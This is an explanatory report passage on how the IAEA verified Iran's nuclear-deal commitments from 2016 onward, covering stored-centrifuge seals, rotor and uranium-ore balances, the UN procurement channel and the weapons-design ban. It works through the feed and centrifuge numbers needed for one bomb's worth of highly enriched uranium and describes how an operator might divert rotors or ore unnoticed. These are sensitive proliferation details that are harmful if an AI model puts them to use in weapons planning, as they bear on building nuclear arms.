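3. When an IR-1 in the working cascades broke down, the IAEA confirmed the failure before Iran took that machine out (paragraph 30).
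4. Iran could then withdraw one IR-1 from Hall B to take its place. The exchange had to be one for one and of the same type (paragraph 29.1).

Inspectors could therefore compare the number of machines Iran withdrew from storage with the number that had failed. If Iran withdrew 52 but only 50 had failed, the extra two were missing or running somewhere they should not have been.

The IAEA reported 48 withdrawals in the two months before November 2016 and 52 in the three months before the end of May 2019. At those rates, roughly 200 to 280 machines a year, 10,000 spares would have lasted for more than 35 years. Most of the stock was idle enrichment capacity, about twice what Natanz was running, and the monitoring was meant to reveal any attempt to use it again. With so many machines in storage, any newly made IR-1 would have been a breach in itself, because Iran could not build more until fewer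 than about 500 were left.

The IAEA tracked even small movements of centrifuge parts. On 2 May 2019, inspectors verified that Iran had taken two IR-1 rotors out of storage and sent them to a declared workshop for tests related to making stable isotopes, a non-uranium use that the deal allowed. However, the IAEA could not use this system to account for centrifuges that had never been under monitoring. *Inspections and Monitoring* warned that the agency might be unable to verify that Iran had declared all its centrifuges.

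### Daily access

Paragraph 71 of the annex gave the IAEA regular access to the relevant buildings at Natanz, including every part of the main and pilot plants, and daily access whenever it asked. Paragraph 51 did the same for Fordow, where inspectors also had to confirm that no undeclared nuclear material was present. Under the rest of Section N, Iran was to issue long-term visas, provide working space at the sites and accept more inspectors.

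Daily access gave the instruments much of their value. Inspectors could read the seals, replace faulty cameras and check the pipework against the design information. To reinstall thousands of centrifuges from Hall B, Iran would have had to carry them across the plant and reconnect them, and inspectors who came every day would almost certainly have noticed.

The visits also let the Agency count machines one by one. At Fordow on 29 May 2019, inspectors found 1,020 IR-1s in six cascades, ten in a separate test layout, one standing alone and 13 in storage. The total was 1,044, the number the deal permitted.

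The IAEA's quarterly reports confirm that inspectors used daily access, but they do not give the number of visits or list the seal openings that needed an explanation. Outsiders therefore could not tell how rigorously the Agency had tested the access Iran granted.

### The scale of the effort

In March 2018 Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, gave the main figures for Iran as a whole:

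- Inspectors spent 3,000 calendar days a year in the country, twice as many as in 2013.
- The Agency had fitted some 2,000 tamper-proof seals to nuclear material and equipment.
- Its cameras in Iran captured hundreds of thousands of images a day, about half of all the images it collected worldwide.

Three thousand inspector-days a year is about eight inspectors in Iran on an average day, across all its nuclear sites. The number of images is harder to interpret because it depends on how often each camera takes a picture. A camera produces 86,400 images a day at one per second, but only 144 at one every ten minutes. Four cameras at the faster rate would produce more than 300,000 images a day, so the total is a poor guide to how much of a plant the cameras covered.

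Much of the increase came before the 2015 deal took effect. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the number of images a day rose by more than 52 percent under the interim accord, and days in the field by about 90 percent. The deal then increased daily images by roughly a quarter and days in the field only slightly. It did more to change the scope of the monitoring, which now included the stored centrifuges and the workshops, and how long Iran had agreed to it.

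### What the equipment depended on

A camera needs servicing because its memory fills up and its batteries, which can carry it through a long power cut, eventually run down. Kamalvandi said in December 2021 in The News International's *Iran says UN can't see nuclear images until sanctions end* that someone has to remove the memory cards when they are full. In September 2021, Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, had already reported that Iran's refusal to let inspectors service the equipment was "seriously compromising" the Agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure*.

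An electronic seal records the opening of its own loop, so it is useful only if the loop closes the one practical way in. It cannot record who opened it or what they removed, so the IAEA links such seals to cameras.

All the equipment needed Iran's permission, and the legal basis for that permission varied by device. When Iran switched off some of the equipment in June 2022, its atomic energy organisation said that 80 percent of the IAEA's cameras operated under the safeguards agreement and would keep recording, the Financial Tribune reported. The monitoring of Hall B and the right to daily visits came from the nuclear deal, and Iran had ended both in February 2021.

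Even if the alarm worked when a seal in Hall B opened at night, the signal went to a room that might be empty until morning. The inspector who read it could ask for an explanation and inform Vienna. The Agency could then report to its board and to the Security Council, but only governments could put pressure on Iran. This process was fast enough to respond to an operator taking centrifuges out of storage, because the machines would have needed weeks or months to produce material for a bomb.

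### The compliance record, January 2016 to May 2019

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that the surplus centrifuges were in Hall B, that the electronic seals and automatic data collection were in place, and that inspectors had daily access on request. For more than three years afterwards, it reported quarterly that Iran was within the main limits on enrichment. Iran did not enrich above 3.67 percent, kept no nuclear material at Fordow and ran no more than 5,060 centrifuges at the main Natanz plant. All the stored centrifuges remained under continuous monitoring.

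The clearest lapses concerned heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and can be used in reactors that produce plutonium. On 17 February 2016, the IAEA measured Iran's stock at 130.9 tonnes, above the limit of 130. Inspectors had already sealed 20 tonnes for export, and the shipment left a week later. A US official acknowledged to Reuters, in a report carried by Rudaw, that Iran had exceeded the limit but had "made no effort to hide" it.

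The second excess was smaller, but it came after a warning from Amano. The stock reached exactly 130.0 tonnes on 25 October 2016, and he raised the matter with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation on 2 November. On 8 November the stock stood at 130.1 tonnes. Iran then offered to send five tonnes abroad and soon added another six. Inspectors had verified and sealed all 11 tonnes by 13 November, according to the IAEA (2016). Iran's plant could make about 20 tonnes a year, so the excess was less than two days' output.

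Reuters (2016) called the heavy water ceiling a "soft limit", with some justification. The annex estimates Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and requires Iran to offer any excess for export, which is looser than the flat cap on enriched uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* argued that heavy water stored abroad should still count for as long as Iran controlled it. On that reading, shipping the surplus abroad would not by itself have brought Iran back under the ceiling.

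Compliance with the uranium limit also depended partly on which material counted. In 2016 the IAEA and Iran were still discussing how to count enriched uranium left in the pipes of a powder plant at Isfahan. The Iran Primer's *Timeline* records that Iran reportedly came close to the 300 kg limit in early 2017, before a large amount of this material was reclassified as unrecoverable. That February the counted stock was 101.7 kg of uranium, about half of the 202.8 kg allowed.

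Outsiders had little chance to check such judgements in the first year. The IAEA's reports of February and November 2016 stated that the stock was below the limit but didn't give its size. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA inspector, and others complained that the reports were too cryptic for readers to follow Iran's compliance (Iran Times, 2016). Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, responded by demanding that the agency protect Iran's confidential information.

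The report of 31 May 2019 raised a more serious question, whether Iran's centrifuge research still complied with the deal. Earlier reports had described the research as "within the limits" of the deal. This one stated only that Iran was using centrifuge types named in the deal and that technical discussions about the IR-6, an advanced model, were continuing. Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6s and tested ten of them with uranium. The deal's annex allowed it to begin testing groups of up to 30 only from about mid-2024. AP's *UN atomic watchdog raises questions of Iran's centrifuge use* noted that the Agency had never before raised doubts about this limit.

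Iran's uranium stock had grown to 174.1 kg, 86 percent of the limit. On 8 May Iran had announced that it would stop carrying out some of its commitments, and the IAEA dates Iran's step-by-step withdrawal from that day. Throughout the period, the IAEA reported that no declared nuclear material was missing and that its evaluation of whether Iran had undeclared material or activities "remained ongoing".

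## Tracking centrifuge parts and uranium ore

A secret enrichment plant would have had no monitors, seals or cameras, but it would still have needed centrifuges and uranium. The deal therefore had inspectors count key centrifuge parts in the workshops that made them and uranium ore concentrate from the mill onward. Anyone equipping a secret plant would have had to take machines and uranium from these counted supplies or build up a secret supply of each.

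### What a hidden plant would need

One significant quantity, 25 kg of U-235, comes in about 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The U-235 fed into a plant has to equal the U-235 that leaves it in the product and the waste, which gives the amount of natural uranium required:

F = P × (xP − xW) / (xF − xW)

Here F is the feed and P the product, both in kilograms of uranium, and xP, xF and xW are the enrichment levels of the product, feed and waste. If the waste still contains 0.3 percent U-235, F is 27.8 × (90 − 0.3) / (0.711 − 0.3), or about 6,070 kg. Ore concentrate is roughly 85 percent uranium by weight, so one bomb requires a little over 7 tonnes of concentrate, or about 18 drums of 400 kg each.

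The number of centrifuges a hidden plant would need depends on their type. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU), and producing the same 27.8 kg from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank critical of the deal, puts the output of an IR-1 in a working cascade at 0.9 SWU a year in its memo *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (2019). Its estimate for an IR-6 cascade works out at about 6.1 SWU a year per machine. To make one bomb's worth in a year, the plant would need about 6,000 IR-1s but fewer than 900 IR-6s.

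### Why rotors and bellows

EEAS's annex singles out the rotor tubes and bellows for tracking, rather than the casing, motor, bearings or pipework. It does not explain why, but there are good engineering reasons. A centrifuge cannot separate anything without a rotor, and the rotor is among the hardest parts to make, whereas many ordinary workshops could make a casing. The rotor must be thin, straight and so well balanced that its wall can move at several hundred metres per second without it breaking apart.

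Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* describes the IR-1's rotor tubes as aluminium, 10.5 cm across and 40 cm long, in an assembly about 180 cm long. Three bellows join four tubes end to end. A long rotor separates more than a short one, but as it accelerates to full speed it passes through speeds at which it bends and vibrates. The bellows, made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, let it flex without breaking. Some centrifuges have a single short tube and need no bellows, so inspectors could not have relied on counting bellows alone.

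Newer rotors are made of carbon fibre, which is lighter for its strength, so they can spin faster. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Centrifuges* traces the carbon-fibre IR-2m to drawings and components of a Pakistani machine supplied by A. Q. Khan, who ran a black market in centrifuge technology. FDD puts the IR-2m's output at about 3.7 SWU a year, four times that of an IR-1.

Making rotors also requires specialised equipment. A flow-forming machine uses rollers to press metal against a spinning steel core, called a mandrel, until it forms a thin, seamless tube. For carbon fibre rotors, a filament-winding machine wraps the fibre and resin around a mandrel. The width of the mandrel determines the width of the tube, so inspectors who find a mandrel the right size for a centrifuge rotor have good reason to ask what it is for.

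The rotor was also the critical part in the deal's production schedule. From the end of the eighth year, Iran could build up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, but had to leave out the rotors until after the tenth year, so the new machines would have been unable to run before then.

### From the workshop to the cascade

Paragraphs 79 and 80 of the annex set out 20 years of monitoring. Iran first had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows, including those already inside centrifuges, and then report each change. Inspectors could count and number these parts and track them with seals and cameras. Iran also had to declare all the flow-forming machines, filament-winding machines and mandrels it used to make the parts, and where it kept them. The IAEA could monitor that equipment continuously to check that Iran was making centrifuges only for purposes the deal allowed.

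*The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a 2015 guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, counts nearly 18,500 IR-1 centrifuges and another 1,000 more advanced machines before the deal took effect. At four tubes and three bellows each, the IR-1s alone held about 74,000 tubes and 55,000 bellows. The 2013 interim accord had already given inspectors managed access to rotor workshops, assembly workshops and stores, according to a report circulated by the UN Security Council (2016). Managed access lets the host country shield sensitive details during a visit. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had supplied the starting inventory, allowed it to be counted and numbered, and declared the production sites and equipment.

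A separate Joint Commission decision of 14 January 2016 covered carbon fibre. Iran was to make rotor tubes from fibre that met an agreed specification and, according to FDD, came from a designated store monitored by the IAEA. Inspectors would have had grounds to question Iran's declared output if the fibre leaving the store did not match the tubes leaving the workshop.

### A worked centrifuge balance

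Over any period, the numbers should satisfy:

opening stock + production = installed + stored + failed

Inspectors can check each term separately. They count the installed machines in the cascades and the stored ones in Hall B and at the workshops. They confirm that a machine has failed before Iran removes it, and they use cameras in the workshops to check production. The IAEA confirmed in its quarterly reports that this work was going on but did not publish the totals, so the figures below are invented. They are based on one rotor per centrifuge and include any loose rotors in the stored total.

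| Rotors | Honest year | Theft from storage | Hidden production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Declared production | 400 | 400 | 350 |
| Total to account for | 10,400 | 10,400 | 10,350 |
| Installed | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Stored | 5,200 | 5,150 | 5,150 |
| Failed | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total found | 10,400 | 10,350 | 10,350 |
| Missing | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Weighing uranium always involves some error, but a count of stored rotors should be exact, so even one missing rotor needs an explanation. Inspectors can also use the numbers on the parts to tell which rotors are missing and when they last saw them.

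Hidden production is harder to catch. If the workshop makes 400 rotors, declares 350 and sends the other 50 elsewhere, its records still balance. Inspectors would have to notice that the cameras recorded 400 tubes coming off the machines. They could also check the fibre store. If each rotor takes 2 kg of fibre, also an invented figure, and the workshop has drawn 800 kg, it has used enough for 400 rotors, 50 more than it declared.

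An operator could also report working machines as failed and divert them. If inspectors accepted the operator's word, five false reports of IR-1 failures a month would yield 60 machines a year. The IAEA had to verify each breakage and supervise the removal, which the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* describes as an extra layer of assurance. The risk from diverted IR-1s was low in any case, since 60 of them would need about a century to produce enough material for one bomb.

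Advanced centrifuges left less room for error. FDD (2022) argued that Iran's needed intensive, continuous monitoring because the diversion of just 650 would be a serious concern. FDD's earlier figures imply that 650 IR-6s would produce nearly 4,000 SWU a year, enough to make material for one bomb in about 16 months. At the table's rate of 50 a year, diverting that many undetected would take 13 years. The production limits also mattered, because 650 was more than three years' output of IR-6s at the permitted rate. Once Iran made advanced rotors in large numbers, 650 would be a smaller share of production and so easier to divert unnoticed in a period without cameras.

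### Following ore to Isfahan

Under ordinary safeguards, the full accounting rules apply only to uranium pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment, so they do not cover ore concentrate, which is produced early in the fuel cycle. The Additional Protocol already covered mines and mills, and the IAEA Bulletin describes the deal's measures as going further.

Paragraph 68 allowed the IAEA to monitor for 25 years whether all uranium ore concentrate "produced in Iran or obtained from any other source" went to the conversion plant at Isfahan or any later conversion plant in Iran. Imports were a real possibility because the deal provided for Iran to receive natural uranium in exchange for the enriched uranium it sold abroad. Paragraph 69 required Iran to give the IAEA the information it needed to verify production and stocks.

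The annex mentions containment and surveillance but leaves the details to arrangements between Iran and the Agency. One workable method is to weigh and seal each drum at the mill or the border, then check its seal and weight on arrival at Isfahan. Once the plant there has purified the uranium, ordinary accountancy applies. The interim accord had already opened the Gchine mine and mill, the Saghand mine and the Ardakan mill to managed access, so the new measures extended an existing practice.

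The balance for concentrate is:

opening stock + milled + imported = delivered to Isfahan + still in storage

Suppose Iran starts the year with 20 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate in storage, mills 40 and imports 60, for a total of 120. If it sends 90 tonnes to Isfahan and inspectors find 23 left in storage, 7 tonnes are missing, which is about enough for one bomb.

Inspectors counting drums would easily notice a missing one, but not powder that never went into a counted drum. They can check a mill's declared output by estimating it from the ore going in. A mill that processes 40,000 tonnes of ore containing 0.1 percent uranium and recovers 85 percent of that uranium should produce 34 tonnes of uranium, or about 40 tonnes of concentrate. If the ore actually contains 0.11 percent, the mill produces about 44 tonnes of concentrate, and the operator can declare 40 and keep 4. Two years of this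 would supply enough uranium for a bomb. The ore balance was therefore much less precise than the rotor count, and its value depended on the IAEA measuring the mill's output directly rather than accepting a declared ore grade.

### Stocks and workshops outside the count

Both balances started from figures Iran supplied. If Iran had 10,700 rotors in January 2016 but declared 10,000, the other 700 would never appear in the calculation, and every later balance could still add up. Inspectors could check the declaration only against findings from earlier visits, purchasing records and intelligence.

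Workshops had the same weakness. Iran had to declare the flow-forming and filament-winding machines that it used to make centrifuge parts, but its missile programme used such machines too. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter of the Belfer Center guide, points out that Iran did not have to declare the missile programme's machines, or its maraging steel, high-strength aluminium and carbon fibre, or give inspectors access to them. Iran could have moved some of this equipment and material to secret rotor production without disturbing any IAEA seals.

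Later events gave this concern some support. Albright and Stricker (2016), in *Iranian Atomic Energy Organization Attempted Carbon Fiber Procurement*, reported that the organisation had tried to buy tons of controlled carbon fibre after the deal took effect, but the supplier and its government refused. They argued that Iran already had enough fibre to replace its existing advanced rotors for several years and might have wanted a stockpile to build a large plant quickly if it left the deal. They did not name the supplier's country, which makes the account hard to check.

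An IAEA report from November 2020, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020), found that Iran was still making rotor tubes from fibre outside the monitored supply. FDD had inferred a year earlier that Iran either had hidden stocks or had obtained the fibre from abroad or from another Iranian organisation. The IAEA was still monitoring the manufacture of the tubes and could count them, so the discrepancy did not imply a hidden workshop. But if Iran could get unmonitored fibre, it could presumably supply an undeclared workshop with it too.

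By then Iran was also using the monitored machines to make centrifuges for cascades that the deal did not allow. The IAEA reported the violation and included the additional rotors in its count, so inspectors still knew how many Iran had made.

The workshop cameras would not have recorded parts bought abroad. Khan had supplied Iran with such parts before, and the November 2020 report described a possible trace of those deliveries. Inspectors had found uranium particles at a location that Iran had not declared, and these were similar to earlier particles that came from imported centrifuge components. Equipment or material from the old programme may therefore have been there, but the particles do not show whether any of it remained usable after 2016.

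### Would the system have exposed a covert route?

The strategy matched what some sceptics had asked for. Albright (2014), a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told the US Senate that a deal should make every Iranian path to a bomb slow and risky, including those through covert sites. JINSA, a Washington group that favours a hard line on Iran, argued that the less a deal rolled back Iran's programme, the stricter its measures would have to be to detect a "sneakout", meaning production at an undeclared facility.

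Supporters of the deal argued that a secret weapons program would have required Iran to hide many things at once. *Inspections and Monitoring* lists a source of uranium, a conversion plant, an enrichment plant and facilities to make metal and weapon parts. Iran could not have enriched uranium secretly with diverted rotors but no uranium, or with diverted ore but no centrifuges or way to make UF6. Each extra site would also have meant more workers, purchases and construction for foreign intelligence services to notice. The chapter judges a complete secret chain very unlikely as long as intelligence agencies kept up their own monitoring. It calls their work "the key" because they had found both Natanz and Fordow before Iran installed the first centrifuges there.

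That argument is strong against a plant built from scratch, but weaker if Iran had started with undeclared parts or material. FDD reported in 2019 that Israeli officials believed uranium traces from a warehouse in Tehran did not match any conversion plant Iran had disclosed. If they were right, at least one stage of the supply chain had been hidden at some point.

Other evidence could fill gaps in the uranium count more easily than gaps in the count of centrifuge parts. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards, but a workshop that makes rotor tubes handles no uranium and may leave nothing distinctive to sample. The chapter therefore predicted that confidence would be lowest in detecting small activities without nuclear material, such as mechanical tests of a new centrifuge. An unbroken record from the rotor workshop had no good substitute, and the IAEA lost that record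 after Iran ended its access in February 2021.

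## Approving Iran's nuclear-related imports

Workshop cameras could not record purchases abroad, so the deal also created a procurement channel. Foreign governments had to get approval through it before anyone in their countries sold Iran nuclear-related goods. The rules are in Annex IV of the deal and Annex B of Security Council resolution 2231, which bound every UN member, not only the parties to the deal. A sale outside the channel broke the rules whatever Iran wanted the goods for, so inspectors who found unapproved equipment would not have had to prove its purpose.

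### What needed approval

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, keeps two control lists, which the IAEA publishes. One covers goods designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and centrifuge rotors. The other covers dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Carbon fibre, for example, can go into rotors or into gas cylinders for cars. The dual-use list sets technical thresholds, so it leaves out weaker grades of fibre.

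The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) required approval for everything on both lists, for related training, finance and brokering, and for Iranian investment in uranium mines abroad. For unlisted goods, exporting governments had to apply only if they themselves judged that Iran could use the goods for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work outside the deal.

Some important nuclear trade was exempt from approval. Suppliers of equipment or finished fuel for light-water reactors, the type at Bushehr, only had to give notice within ten days of the sale. Exporters had to give ten days' advance notice of work on three projects that the deal provided for: isotope production at Fordow, the redesign of the Arak reactor and the exchange of Iran's surplus enriched uranium for natural uranium.

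### One application from start to finish

The Procurement Working Group of the Joint Commission's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) explains the procedure for exporting countries. If an Italian company had an order for high-strength carbon fibre from an Iranian maker of gas cylinders, the application would have gone through these steps:

1. The company applies to the Italian government, because companies cannot apply to the UN themselves. Iran's industry ministry signs a certificate stating what the fibre is for. If the fibre were for the nuclear programme, Iran's atomic energy organisation would sign instead.
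2. Italy sends the proposal to the Security Council. It describes the fibre, identifies the exporter and importer, and gives the address where the buyer will use it. The Council passes the proposal to an EU coordinator, who forwards it to the working group within one working day.
3. The working group consists of China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and, until May 2018, the United States. Members have 20 working days to approve or reject the sale, and any of them can ask for ten more. One rejection blocks it. If nobody has rejected it after 30 working days, the group recommends approval.
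4. After a rejection, two members can ask the full Joint Commission to reconsider. It has ten working days and also decides by consensus, so the government that objected can block the sale again.
5. The coordinator sends the recommendation to the Security Council. It takes effect unless the Council adopts a resolution against it within five working days.
6. The Council gives Italy a letter of approval that can travel with the shipment. Italy supplies any missing details of the export licence, contract and transport before the fibre leaves, and tells the Council and the IAEA within ten days of the sale.
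7. Italy can check that the fibre is really at the cylinder factory. Iran has to permit this, but the two governments must agree on how to do it. The Joint Commission can lend experts.

The working group effectively decided whether a sale went ahead, because any of the Council's five permanent members could veto a resolution, which made the Council unlikely to overturn a recommendation. Iran belonged to the group and had a vote on every sale to itself. A government that objected because of secret intelligence therefore had to decide how much to explain in front of Iran. The Joint Commission's procedures (2016) let members take confidentiality into account when giving their reasons.

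A straightforward case would take about 25 working days, or five weeks, and an extension would make it seven. A rejection followed by a review could bring the total to about ten weeks. The first approvals took six weeks. The Council received two proposals for dual-use goods on 6 October 2016 and approved both on 17 November (Cardi, 2017, *Second six-month report of the Facilitator*).

### What the IAEA could see

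The IAEA had no vote on proposed imports, and its information about them depended on the type of goods and their declared purpose. Under EEAS's *Annex IV*, the coordinator sent the IAEA a copy of any proposal for goods meant for Iran's permitted nuclear activities, and the working group could invite the agency to observe the discussion. Once goods from the nuclear list had arrived, Iran had to give the IAEA access to the places where Iran intended to use them.

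The IAEA had much less information about dual-use goods for ordinary industry. It did not receive the application for the carbon fibre in the example and learned of the sale only through Italy's notice. The annex gave Italy, not the IAEA, the right to check the fibre at the factory. Inspectors could still have asked to visit under the Additional Protocol, but the routine check depended on a government whose own company had made the sale. The six-monthly UN reports from 2016 to 2021 do not give the number of such checks, so it is unclear how often exporting governments made them.

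Rotor materials are dual-use goods, which created a weak point in the approval process. A certificate falsely stating that the materials were for gas cylinders would have kept the application away from the IAEA, which was best placed to compare it with Iran's centrifuge production. The governments in the working group would have had to detect the false claim themselves.

### How much the channel was used

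Each year the Security Council chose one of its ambassadors as "Facilitator" to handle correspondence on the resolution and report every six months. *Six-month report of the Facilitator* (Oyarzun Marchesi, 2016) recorded only one proposal through the channel in the first half-year. It arrived on 26 April 2016, and the country that submitted it withdrew it on 1 June.

Use then grew quickly. The *Fourth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Cardi, 2017) counted 24 proposals by December 2017, and the *Fifth six-month report of the Facilitator* (van Oosterom, 2018) counted 37 by June 2018. Growth then slowed, with the total reaching 44 in the *Eighth six-month report of the Facilitator* (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019) and 52 in the *Eleventh six-month report of the Facilitator* (Byrne Nason, 2021). The table breaks these running totals into periods. It counts each decision in the period when it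 was made, so the outcomes in a row may not add up to the proposals submitted.

| Period | Months | Submitted | Approved | Rejected | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2017 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| January to December 2017 | 11 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| December 2017 to June 2018 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| June 2018 to December 2019 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| December 2019 to June 2021 | 18 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
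| Total | 65 | 52 | 37 | 5 | 10 |

About 71 percent of the proposals were approved and 10 percent were rejected. Withdrawn proposals are harder to interpret, because a government might have withdrawn one to avoid rejection or because the sale had fallen through. UN confidentiality rules kept the goods and the applicants secret, so outsiders cannot tell which proposals caused concern.

Only five countries had submitted proposals by June 2021, and some of them were not parties to the deal. Fifteen of the first 18 proposals came from one of the UN's regional groups, according to a briefing from the Facilitator, *Implementation of Security Council Resolution 2231* (UN Security Council, 2017).

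### Why there were so few applications

Fifty-two proposals in almost five and a half years is fewer than ten a year. Slow review may have discouraged some exporters, who had to wait several weeks for a decision that any one government could block. The average time from submission to decision was 46 calendar days in July 2017 and stayed close to 50 in later reports. That is about the seven weeks a case took with an extension, which suggests members often used the extra time.

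The length of the review hardly changed, so it cannot explain the later fall in applications. Exporters submitted 13 proposals in the six months to June 2018 and seven in the following 18 months, when the average wait was still about 50 days.

US sanctions fit the timing better, since the United States announced when it left the deal in May 2018 that it would reimpose all the sanctions it had lifted. UN approval did not protect banks, insurers or shipping companies from US penalties, and many of these companies did more business in the United States than in Iran. In December 2020 Iran's ambassador to the UN complained that US sanctions had made the deal's benefits "almost completely inaccessible".

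Iran had an obvious interest in blaming Washington, but notifications for two of the exempt projects also fell. In the first half of 2018, van Oosterom recorded two notifications each for the isotope project at Fordow and the Arak reactor. Pecsteen de Buytswerve recorded none for either in the second half of 2019, and Byrne Nason recorded none in the first half of 2021. These sales needed no approval, so slow review could not have held them back. In late 2019 Iran protested that the United States was about to end a sanctions waiver for Fordow and that this would prevent the work there. Notifications for light-water reactors continued, with eight, five and seven in the same three periods. They were probably for Bushehr, which Russia built and supplies.

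Demand from the nuclear programme was also low, since Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges and the Bushehr trade was exempt. But Iran's oil, chemical and car industries use pumps, machine tools and alloys from the dual-use list. They would normally need more than a few purchases a year, so low nuclear demand is only a partial explanation.

Some buyers may have avoided the channel altogether. The number of applications cannot show whether they did, because it would be low whether Iran was buying little or buying illegally.

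### Alleged purchases outside the channel

In January 2017 a UN official told the Security Council that the Secretary-General had received no report of nuclear-related sales that broke the rules and knew of no public information about any (UN Security Council, *Non-proliferation*, 2017). Six months earlier, Albright and Stricker had published their account of Iran's attempt to buy carbon fibre. No sale took place, so their account is consistent with the official's statement. The attempt could still have been a breach, because Annex IV barred Iran from even seeking listed goods for nuclear activities outside the deal, though Albright and Stricker could only suggest what the fibre was for.

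In November 2020, the IAEA found that Iran was using unmonitored fibre for rotor tubes. This is stronger evidence because it came from inspectors, but it does not prove that Iran had imported the fibre.

The UN had little ability to investigate such cases. When the deal took effect, the Council closed the panel of experts that had looked into violations of the earlier sanctions. Oyarzun Marchesi reported that the Council did not intend to monitor the parties' compliance with the deal continuously, because the deal had its own procedures for that.

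Two arms cases from 2016, which fell under a different part of Annex B, show how the new arrangement handled accusations. Two governments reported that their navies had found weapons on ships near the Gulf of Oman and in the northern Indian Ocean, and concluded that the weapons came from Iran. The Facilitator wrote to Iran's ambassador about each case. Iran's mission denied that Iran had ever made such deliveries, but by January 2017 it had not formally answered either letter.

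UN staff could examine seized goods. In October 2022 they inspected cruise missile parts that the United Kingdom had seized at sea and found them consistent with Iranian designs, according to the United Nations (2022). But they could do this only after a government had caught a shipment and handed over the evidence. The lack of confirmed nuclear cases in the UN reports is therefore only weak evidence that Iran bought nothing outside the channel.

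### Decline after 2018 and the end in 2025

The channel kept working after the United States left the deal and gave up its seat on the working group. As a member of the Security Council, the United States could still have proposed a resolution against an approved sale, but any other permanent member could have vetoed it. The two rejections recorded between June 2018 and December 2019 probably came from the remaining members of the group, which suggests that other governments were also willing to block sales.

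Disputes in the Council also weakened the system. The Suppliers Group revises its lists as technology changes, and in August 2017 the Council adopted the latest versions for the channel. The Facilitator proposed another update in November 2019, but one Council member put it on hold. Byrne Nason's report still used the 2017 lists in June 2021. Goods added after the 2017 versions needed approval only if the exporting government judged them a risk.

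The United States also disputed that the channel still existed. In letters to the Council in August and September 2020, it said it had restored the earlier UN sanctions, which would have ended the channel. Most other members did not accept that it could do this after leaving the deal. The United States withdrew the letters in February 2021 and acknowledged that the rules on import approval remained in force.

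That month Iran ended the IAEA's monitoring of centrifuge workshops. Inspectors could no longer compare the materials Iran had permission to import with the parts it was making, so they could learn less about the nuclear programme from an approved application. Between late June and December 2022, the Council received eight notifications of exempt trade, but no new proposal was both submitted and approved. Correspondence on the resolution as a whole also declined. Van Oosterom counted 81 notes among Council members in the first half of 2018, while Frazier (2024), in *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*, counted 12 in the second half of 2024, when the Joint Commission did not meet.

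The approval requirement was due to expire with the rest of the resolution on 18 October 2025, or earlier if a party used the snapback procedure to restore the old sanctions. If the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, exporters would have needed to give ten working days' notice instead of getting approval, but the IAEA never reached that conclusion.

Britain, France and Germany completed the snapback procedure on 28 September 2025, which in their view ended the procurement channel three weeks early. Russia and China rejected the snapback as invalid, but they consider all of Resolution 2231 to have expired on 18 October. Both sides therefore treat the channel as closed but disagree about what replaced it. If the snapback was valid, the earlier UN restrictions on nuclear-related sales to Iran are back in force. If it was not, no Iran-specific UN rule covers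 these goods, and sales depend on each exporting country's own licensing.

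## Checking the ban on weapons design work and reaching undeclared sites

Import approvals and the counts of rotors and ore dealt with physical goods. Section T of the deal's nuclear annex also banned work on designing a nuclear weapon, some of which a small team could do without any uranium. To check this ban, inspectors might have had to enter laboratories and test sites that Iran had never declared. Section Q gave them a procedure for getting access, with a limit of 24 days.

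### What Section T banned

In Section T, a single paragraph in the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* (2016), Iran undertook not to simulate nuclear explosives on computers. It also agreed to avoid three kinds of equipment: certain explosive detonation systems, instruments for recording very fast explosions, and a type of neutron source. The Joint Commission could approve the detonation systems and recording instruments for non-nuclear purposes, "subject to monitoring", but not the computer models or the neutron sources.

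The ban covers designing, developing, acquiring and using these items, but the paragraph of the deal that sets it out doesn't mention keeping them. It is therefore unclear whether Iran had to give up equipment it already owned in 2015, and the paragraph didn't require Iran to report that equipment.

A computer simulation, like a rotor workshop, leaves no uranium traces for inspectors to sample, and some explosives tests involve no nuclear material. The equipment also has ordinary uses. Blanc (2017) points out in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* that oil exploration laboratories use multi-point detonation systems, for example. Inspectors who found one would still have had to work out what it was for.

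The deal also gave inspectors no routine for checking the ban. The sections on rotors and other enrichment methods gave the IAEA explicit rights to count equipment or enter sites, but Section T, which contains the ban, does not mention the IAEA. *Inspections and Monitoring* predicted that bans of this kind would be "quite difficult to verify".

### The 2017 dispute over inspections

In August 2017 Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, met Amano and pressed for wider inspections. She argued that robust verification depended on access to any location in Iran about which the IAEA had relevant information, according to The Algemeiner's *Head of UN Watchdog Highlights Serious Gap in Iran Nuclear Deal Verification*.

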